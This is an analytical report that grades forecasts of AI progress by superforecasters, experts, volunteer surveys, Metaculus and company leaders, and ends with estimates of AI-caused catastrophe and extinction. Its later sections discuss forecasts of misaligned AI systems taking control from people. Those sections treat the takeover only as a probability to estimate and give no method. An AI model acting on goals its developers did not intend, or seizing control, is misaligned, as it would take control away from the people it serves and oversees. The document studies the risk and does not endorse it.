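The time-horizon question uses measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and about 20 minutes below the experts' median.

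Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts also underestimated it, but by less. The conclusion about superforecasters may already be out of date. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2037.

The FrontierMath comparison is subject to the same bias as questions that settle early, because its deadline is 2030. The questions about the end of 2026 are better evidence, since that date has almost arrived. Todd, a member of the panel, also chose which forecasts to discuss.

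Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there have been none. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than those on benchmarks. It seems easier to predict how quickly companies change than how quickly models improve.

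The Forecasting Research Institute has not yet published a systematic comparison of the LEAP groups' accuracy. The tenth LEAP survey, which ran in June and July 2026, collected forecasts of health, wealth and happiness. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives no scores for forecasts from earlier surveys.

The public still expects slower AI progress than people close to the technology do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic's staff. Only 5% of American workers, but more than half of Anthropic's staff, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. Anthropic's employees see new models early, but they also have a financial interest in the company's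 success.

### AI researchers and the great problems of mathematics

The largest surveys of AI researchers have far more respondents than LEAP but require much less effort from each one. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The December 2024 round had over 1,000 respondents who had published at leading conferences, but its results came out only in 2026. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054.

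In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. The researchers' median forecast for such a result, made less than two years earlier, was 28 years too late. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Researchers may have thought 2026 was possible even though their median date for solving mathematics problems was 2054. But dates from surveys like this one depend heavily on the question, as Sarma and colleagues point out. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Those tasks include solving mathematics problems, so a date seven years later for that task makes little sense. The two questions were not answered by all the same people, but it seems unlikely that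 the typical researcher had worked out a consistent set of dates.

LEAP's experts were much closer when they answered a similar question in August and September 2025. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These forecasts imply a 50% chance by the late 2030s. The experts had the advantage of answering just after AI had won gold at the Olympiad, and their question also counted help from AI.

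Their 10% for 2027 will probably still earn a good score. Under LEAP's rules, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that mathematicians must generally accept a solution, and at least two years must pass after its publication, before the Clay institute will recognize it. A solution from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the question for 2027 should settle as "no". The only earlier winner, a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years to be accepted for the prize. With a similar delay, the question for 2030 would also settle as "no".

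Dan Mayland, the superforecaster the institute interviewed, noticed the two-year rule and put only 2% on 2027. His forecast will score better than the experts' 10%, and it should, because reading the rules carefully is part of forecasting. But either number would mislead a minister who wanted to know when AI would be able to solve such problems.

### Why the forecasts were too low

One cause was relying on the pace of change before AI was involved. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and Mayland did this for the Millennium Prize Problems. The seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average, and mathematicians had solved one, which makes one solution in 700 "problem-years". With six problems left, that rate gives a 6/700, or 0.9%, chance of a solution in any given year, and a 4% to 5% chance between autumn 2025 and the end of 2030.

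The calculation from the historical rate is sound for human mathematicians, but the question was about a new way of doing mathematics. Panellists clearly saw this, since their median for 2030 was about 20%. Mayland went up to 40%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested that his company might be close to a solution. It is hard to know how far to move from the historical rate. Someone who ignored it whenever a company announced a breakthrough would have made terrible forecasts of direct air capture.

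The same caution may prove right for technology that has to be installed in the real world. Mayland expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, compared with the experts' median of 7.3%. He reasoned that regulation and manufacturing would slow the rollout even if the software was ready.

A second cause was that forecasters expected progress to return to an older, slower trend. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and that many of Todd's forecasts ended up halfway between the two rates. The faster trend continued. Using a formula to extrapolate the trend does not avoid this problem, because someone has to decide which years to include.

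LEAP's time-horizon forecasts appear to rest on the same assumption. The median expert expected the time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, doubling about every seven months. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert's date for eight hours was 2030. The two medians may come from different people, but together they suggest that many experts expected progress to slow sharply as soon as 2026 ended. The superforecasters' date of 2028 was more consistent with their own forecast for 2026.

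Todd's third explanation is that people assume benchmark scores rise in a straight line. On many tests, scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. On such a curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a model scores 2% on a new test and the next year's model scores 4%. The "steady odds" column below assumes that the odds of solving a problem keep growing by the same factor each year, slightly more than two.

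| Years after the first score | Straight line | Steady odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% |
| 10 | 22% | 96% |

Both columns fit the first two scores perfectly, so a forecaster can't use those scores to choose between them. Scores on earlier tests are more useful for this, and they often looked more like the second column. Todd reports making better forecasts after correcting for both the slower trend and the straight line. Some forecasters did not extend any trend. The median forecast for Cybench in the 2025 AI Digest survey was 20 points too low, and when Epoch AI read respondents' explanations, it found that several had written that the test was hard without considering how quickly scores were already rising.

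### How much four benchmarks can show about skill

In the XPT, experts gave the actual outcomes on four AI questions higher probabilities than superforecasters did. The experts' probability was 2.3 times the superforecasters' for MATH, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the Olympiad. If the four questions count as separate tests, multiplying these ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1.

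But faster progress in language models raised the scores on all four questions, so they were not independent tests. If the four outcomes count as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The same reasoning applies to the superforecasters' average of 9.7%. Well-calibrated forecasters are sometimes surprised, so a single surprise of this size does not prove bad judgement. The repeated underestimates of progress, on Hypermind in 2021, in the XPT in 2022 and in LEAP in 2025, are more worrying. The forecasters had different information, and those in the later studies could learn from the earlier misses. One XPT participant cited the Hypermind result as a warning not to underestimate progress. The repeated error is good evidence that these groups shared a bias on AI benchmarks, which averaging superforecasters with experts would not have removed.

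There is much less evidence on which group is better. If AI and climate technology count as one surprise each, the experts came closer on AI and the superforecasters came closer on climate technology. A fairer comparison needs questions where a single new AI model can't determine most of the answers. LEAP has many of these, on subjects such as electricity use, self-driving cars, hiring and drug discovery, but most won't resolve until 2030 or later.

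## How volunteer communities and company leaders predicted AI progress

Researchers recruited the participants in the XPT and LEAP, and most of them expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. People who sign up on their own to forecast AI are usually more excited or more worried about it. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is the clearest record of such a group. Half of its 421 respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected AGI, a less demanding milestone, two decades later than that.

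Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
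| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the model starts with and 1 is that of a strong human solution.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high, partly because respondents expected companies to train hard for a test that features in their product launches. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, but the organisers had given respondents an outdated starting score of 35%. AI Digest later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%, but the corrected score of 72.6% doubles the error to nearly 13 points.

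Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it. That is far better than the British COVID-19 experts did. However, only a minority of respondents gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. On revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

### Revenue, public concern and danger ratings

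The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the organisers' starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to about $22 billion, so the outdated number explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple.

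Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion. In a review of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra first blamed misreading the question as being about total revenue in 2025 rather than December's revenue multiplied by twelve. But the forecast probably came from multiplying the organisers' starting figure, in which case the misreading made no difference.

Respondents instead overestimated the change in public opinion. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to quadruple, but it rose only slightly. This may be because people who follow AI every day overestimate how much others think about it, though Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a round number.

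The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy (a model's ability to act and improve itself without people) and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings counted as having risen. Nobody could settle a further question about persuasion, so it is excluded here. The three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time.

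Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the respondents' explanations show why they got the last one wrong. Many argued, correctly as far as Epoch AI knows, that models would struggle to devise new kinds of threat. But the rating could also rise if models gave non-experts meaningful help, and respondents underestimated that help. In Active Site's laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters expected models to help novices more than the models actually did. A developer's rating and a trial with real novices evidently measure different things.

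### A new model in the middle of the survey

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the ranked respondents made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 afterwards.

According to Epoch AI, the first group's median for FrontierMath was about 30 points too low and the second group's about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% was close to the actual result because these errors partly offset each other. If the organisers had closed the survey before Christmas, the median would have been another large underestimate.

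Forecasting later also improved people's leaderboard rankings. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came 16th overall and 14th among those who forecast after o3, so only two of the top 16 had forecast before it, including Cotra, who answered on 13 December. Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo came eighth among the 138 early forecasters but 41st overall. An official who chose advisers from the overall ranking would partly be selecting people for answering late.

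The organisers hoped to learn which views about AI go with accurate forecasts. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, but a gap at least that large would appear 39% of the time if there were no real difference between the groups.

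The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, the accurate benchmark forecasts suggest human-level machines are on track for 2030, the respondents' median date. The forecasts' accuracy is weak evidence for that date, because two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about human-level machines if one of them thinks the tests leave out most of what makes real work difficult. Epoch AI points to this view of the tests as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that such machines are several decades away.

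Officials also cannot assume that forecasters will keep erring in the same direction. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours, and by early March that already looked too low. The August follow-up on Planned Obsolescence (2026) estimated that milestones across five areas were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, although several people whose views Cotra respects had warned in January that the forecasts were probably too bold. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while no AI had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests.

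### Metaculus and the charge of guessing

Metaculus has been collecting AI forecasts for much longer, but it published its own analysis of them in 2023. It was responding to a claim that the community's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance", with a Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better). Metaculus objected that this figure came from a small subset of its questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions settled by then, the community scored 0.207. The platform's own formula, which gives more weight to people with good records and then moves the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

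Metaculus compared these scores with 0.25, the score from always answering 50%, and 0.33, the expected score from picking probabilities at random. It also pointed out that even ideal forecasters score badly on very uncertain questions. For example, someone who knows that an event has a 40% chance of happening still expects a Brier score of 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

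The community was probably not guessing, but 0.25 is an easy score to beat. If 30% of the questions settled "yes", a person who answered 30% every time would have done about as well as the community. Metaculus' simulation also shows that luck has a large effect on a score from only 64 questions, so it is hard to prove either side right.

The community had a clearer lead on 88 questions with numerical answers. Metaculus scored these by, in effect, averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, such as whether a benchmark score will exceed 50%, 51%, and so on. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the permitted range. The platform's formula scored 0.103 here, slightly worse than the plain median. The community had been overconfident on the questions it got most wrong, and extremising made that worse.

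*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) looked for bias in the forecasts from a contest with cash prizes that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. By June 2023, 69 of the contest's 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the contest showed no bias overall. An official who looked only at the overall result would have missed the underestimate of benchmark progress.

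Prieto concluded that the forecasts were slightly better than chance (an even spread of probability) and worse than the platform's average. That comparison is harsh, because forecasting on some questions closed up to two years before the answer was known. Some questions also had little to do with AI, such as a group about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

In an earlier contest, a selected group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had an average log score of 1.77 on numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the open contest (higher is better). This is weak evidence that a small, well-chosen team forecasts better than a crowd, because the group's score is based on only 11 questions, which were different from those in the open contest.

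In a newer Metaculus result covering all subjects, the community forecast has consistently ranked among the ten best entries on the site's leaderboard, so hardly any member beats it for long. This is a good reason to prefer the community median to a favourite forecaster, but it does not show how accurate the median is on AI.

### Grading a story about the future

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its writers forecast AI professionally but work outside AI developers and official bodies. They included dozens of details that people could later check.

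In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. At a pace of 50%, a change that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality. They estimated the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026, and by July, with more data, the estimate was about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

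Coding ability improved more slowly than in the story, but revenue grew faster. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the real score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the story, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Todd notes that in September 2026 the largest AI company in the story earns $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

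The result also depends on how the graders average the predictions. Grouping them by category first gave a pace of 58% to 66% in February, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, so it is reassuring that they chose the method that made their work look worse. They also had to decide which version of one prediction to grade, because they had published a faulty graph of how quickly AI's coding time horizon would grow. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph and 104% of the pace in a corrected version of their model.

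A pace below 100% is less of a failure than it sounds. Todd explains that the story followed the single course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. They already thought events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

### How company leaders did

In an October 2026 review, Todd found that company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated AI progress, and only slightly. People who took a leader's "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. That is a generous standard, since 18 months is three times as long as predicted.

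The best-known example is a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interpreted this charitably as a forecast about Anthropic alone and still found that it had probably not come true. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, was putting the company's share at "pretty much 100%". Cherny is not a neutral source, since his product writes the code. But if he is right, AI reached 90% of Anthropic's code a few months later than Amodei predicted, and essentially all of it within the twelve months he gave.

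Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a technology blog post, came to a similar view. The blogger had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but came to think it was wrong mainly because it was too simple. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades by strict deadlines and marks the forecast as a miss. It also marks as misses Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, but the site picks the predictions it considers loudest, so it is bound to include some of the worst.

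A government drafting a law that will take three years to pass can tolerate a forecast that places an event a year too early, but a regulator deciding whether to hold back a model next month can't. Company leaders also rarely give probabilities. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a claim that "we may be in a world where" something happens, and the leader can take credit if it happens or point to the "may" if it doesn't.

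Still, bold industry figures sometimes predicted advances that most forecasters missed. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%, but OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

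It is too early to judge Anthropic's most ambitious forecast. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research knew of no other AI company with an official forecast of when such systems would arrive.

### What developers know and what they gain

Developers' main advantage is that they can test models before outsiders know the models exist. When the 2025 survey opened, the best FrontierMath score respondents knew of was 2%. OpenAI announced o3's score a few weeks later. An OpenAI employee who had seen that result in early December would have known that the volunteers' median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

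Developers also know how much computing power they are using and what they plan to train next. Ten months after *AI 2027* came out, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released in February 2025, but they were extremely uncertain. They were therefore unsure how much computing power companies were already using, which is one of the main inputs to their forecasts.

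In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Kokotajlo had put even odds on AI replacing the best human AI researchers before 2029, but now he and his co-authors all thought it would probably happen in 2027. They were among the best-informed outside forecasters, yet a report on one company made their predicted dates much earlier. Anthropic's own researchers had presumably noticed the acceleration before the report.

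Outsiders do get some of this knowledge, but often from the company itself. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR considered this an underestimate because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on a factor of two after weighing these and other estimates. Lifland and colleagues think the employees probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that the rise in their estimates over time is still informative, as long as the overestimation has not grown too.

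AI developers have strong reasons to make bold claims. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers see company leaders' predictions of human-level AI as marketing, and that such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Predicting an early date can also attract staff who want to be there when human-level AI arrives. Leaders may still be sincere, since people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to found an AI company. But listeners can't tell from a single public statement how much of it is salesmanship.

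A company leader can also help make a forecast come true. Amodei could encourage Anthropic's engineers to let AI write their code, while volunteer forecasters had no such influence. His forecast was therefore partly a statement of the company's plans, and it was more reliable for Anthropic than for a bank or a hospital.

Companies may have a commercial incentive to publish low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The volunteers who gave low forecasts for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench assumed this incentive would keep published scores down, but companies reported large gains anyway.

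### Whether the volunteers really did better

The median respondent to the 2025 survey predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the superforecasters and experts in the XPT had, partly because the survey was easier. Its respondents were forecasting about a year ahead, while the XPT's participants were forecasting two years or more ahead and answered before the release of ChatGPT. By the time of the survey, anyone following AI had also seen several forecasts turn out too low.

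FrontierMath allows a closer comparison because LEAP's panellists also forecast it. Todd joined that panel in August 2025 and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The volunteers had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and they made their forecasts more than six months before Todd made his, so later information can't explain their advantage. However, they had seen a starting score from OpenAI's own testing, which was higher than Epoch AI's and may have pushed their forecasts up.

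Knowledge of AI is one possible explanation. Most respondents had worked in the field or studied it, and those who explained high forecasts often gave technical reasons, such as how well a test suits models that reason step by step. But Epoch AI compared respondents by when they expected human-level machines, not by their experience, so its results do not show whether experience helped.

The volunteers may also have done well because people who expect fast progress chose to take part, and 2025 was a year of fast progress. If optimism were all that mattered, the respondents with the earliest dates for human-level machines should have been the most accurate, but they were not. This is only partial evidence against the explanation, because almost everyone in the survey was optimistic by LEAP's standards, with ninety per cent expecting human-level machines by 2040. A better test would include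 questions on which optimists are likely to be wrong. The survey had one such question, on public concern, and the volunteers' forecast was three times too high.

In a fair comparison, volunteers, experts and superforecasters would answer the same questions in the same week, using the same starting figures. The organisers would calculate a trend line at the same time and score it alongside the groups' forecasts, since a group that can't beat the trend adds little. They would compare medians with medians, because the best of 400 volunteers will nearly always beat the median of an expert panel. Developers' staff could submit sealed forecasts, which would remove the publicity that makes their leaders' statements hard to interpret. Staff would have to skip questions about their own company's next release, or answer them separately.

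The 2026 edition of the volunteer survey closed on 25 January and covers benchmarks, revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. LEAP's panellists have also made forecasts for the end of 2026, so the two groups' records will soon cover the same period. However, the groups answered in different months, and in 2026 answering a few months later was a large advantage. Analysts can allow for this by measuring how much more accurate each group was than a trend line based on the data available the day it answered.

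## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenue are usually scored within a year or two. Ministers most want forecasts of whether AI will kill a large share of humanity or take control away from people, and these may never be scored. Such an event would be rare, and forecasters usually estimate its probability up to 2100, by which time most of them will have died. Older long-range forecasts offer little guidance. Open Philanthropy found that the people who made them rarely stated how confident they were, and that most of the forecasts have no simple baseline to compare them with.

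The Brier score also fails to reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because forecasters only receive a score if humanity survives. A forecaster who announced a probability p that AI will kill everyone would then receive a score of p². Lower scores are better, so announcing 0% gives the best score, even for a forecaster who believes the probability is 20%.

Broader definitions of catastrophe can make forecasts hard to verify. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also counts an "unrecoverable collapse", such as a human population that stays below one million for at least a million years. A forecast of that outcome could not be confirmed until at least a million years after the collapse.

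### Estimates from the XPT

Participants in the XPT forecast these events in 2022. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. "Extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

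| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Waiting until 2100 will not show who was right, because humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 1.03 (0.9962/0.97). About 112 separate worlds like ours would all have to survive to favour it by 20 to 1.

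The superforecasters did not dismiss the risk. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, which was higher than their estimate for AI, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

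These numbers look more precise than they are. The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. Respondents gave much lower estimates if they had seen examples of unlikely events expressed as odds. The effect on superforecasters is probably smaller because they have more practice with probabilities, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, accepted that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of such low probabilities.

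### Samotsvety's 25%

The small forecasting team Samotsvety (2022) published a much higher estimate, a 25% chance that by 2100 AI systems with goals their developers did not intend will take control from people (a "misaligned AI takeover"). Readers soon compared this with forecasts of around 2% on Metaculus and wondered how two groups of experienced forecasters could differ by a factor of ten.

The Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasts are both for 2100 but cover different events. Hadshar lists two Metaculus forecasts, 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction. An AI system that took over the world's governments and left everyone alive would count toward Samotsvety's forecast but not toward either of these. Samotsvety's forecast also assumes that no earlier catastrophe stops people from developing advanced AI, which raises the probability slightly.

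If only 16% of takeovers killed more than a tenth of humanity, a 25% chance of a takeover would imply a 4% chance of a catastrophe by that route, and the two groups would hardly disagree. People who expect a takeover usually expect it to be deadlier than that, so part of the gap probably reflects real disagreement. Finding out how much would require asking both groups the same question.

Samotsvety's members also disagreed with each other, with 11 individual forecasts ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The team discarded the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds for the rest. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, worry about AI. The team separately combined the forecasts of the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined Samotsvety, and the result was 14%.

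Eli Lifland, who collected the forecasts, gives Metaculus little weight on this subject because the platform rewards people for making quick forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done as much work as reading Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems will seek power. Most of Samotsvety's members had at least read or skimmed that report, and the team discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. This surely made them better informed, but people who have worked through the same argument together are also likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same number separately.

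### From short-run accuracy to long-run trust

Samotsvety's members, like superforecasters, earned their reputations on questions that resolved within months. The evidence is weak for most of the premises behind the common argument that forecasters with a good record also deserve more trust about 2100.

Either superforecasters or experts must first have the better record. In the XPT, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. In the laboratory trial with novices, Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters came closest. The median superforecaster expected 8% of novices to complete the tasks with the internet alone and 16% to complete them with language models, while the median virologist expected 30% and 40%. The actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%. This comparison covers one trial and only 17 virologists, so it is modest evidence that forecasting skill matters more than laboratory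 experience, and the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate.

The winning group's skill must also last for decades. The best test is *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, in which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists beat the generalists on nuclear weapons. They had no advantage on borders even at short range, and accuracy on borders fell faster as the range increased. So some skill can last for 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, which AI has not done, and they admit that the samples were small and the forecasters rushed.

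Judging forecasts of extinction by a forecaster's record on other questions assumes that skill carries over between them. Forecasting an AI model's score on a mathematics test mainly requires judging how fast models are improving. Forecasting extinction also requires judging whether an AI system would have a reason to kill people, whether it could reach those in remote places, and whether governments would stop it in time. No question resolved so far tests those judgements together.

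The final premise is that more accurate forecasters estimate the risk differently from everyone else. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks. An official who accepted all the other premises still could not use this record to choose between estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

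Short-run skill may still matter despite the near-zero correlation, because 38 settled questions measure skill too roughly to rule out a real relationship, especially when a single advance in language models decided several of them. In a study of a related risk by Parry and colleagues, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory results put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%.

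### Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT's organisers used reciprocal scoring to reward careful answers to questions that would not be resolved for decades. Under this method, forecasters earn a good score by predicting what another group will forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that if a forecaster thinks the other group consists of careful people with good records, the best guess at the group's answer is the forecaster's own best guess at the truth.

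The method can also reward laziness. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The lazy outcomes are no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and everyone expects careful people to reach the same answer.

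Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast questions such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for the best Brier score, a second competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters most closely, and a third could win them by lottery, regardless of accuracy. On the main measure, the reciprocal scoring group was about as accurate as the Brier group, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier group.

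Scoring participants on how well they predict superforecasters' forecasts works well for questions about next month, on which participants could reasonably expect superforecasters to be close to the truth. For 2100, participants may think the other group is badly wrong. An expert who believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects superforecasters to say 0.4% earns the best score by predicting 0.4%. The XPT let participants state their own forecasts separately, so the expert could still record 10%, but the score would not measure whether 10% was reasonable.

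Private information causes a similar problem, because a forecaster who has seen an unpublished test result has no reason to use it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This solution works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but not for a result that an AI company keeps private.

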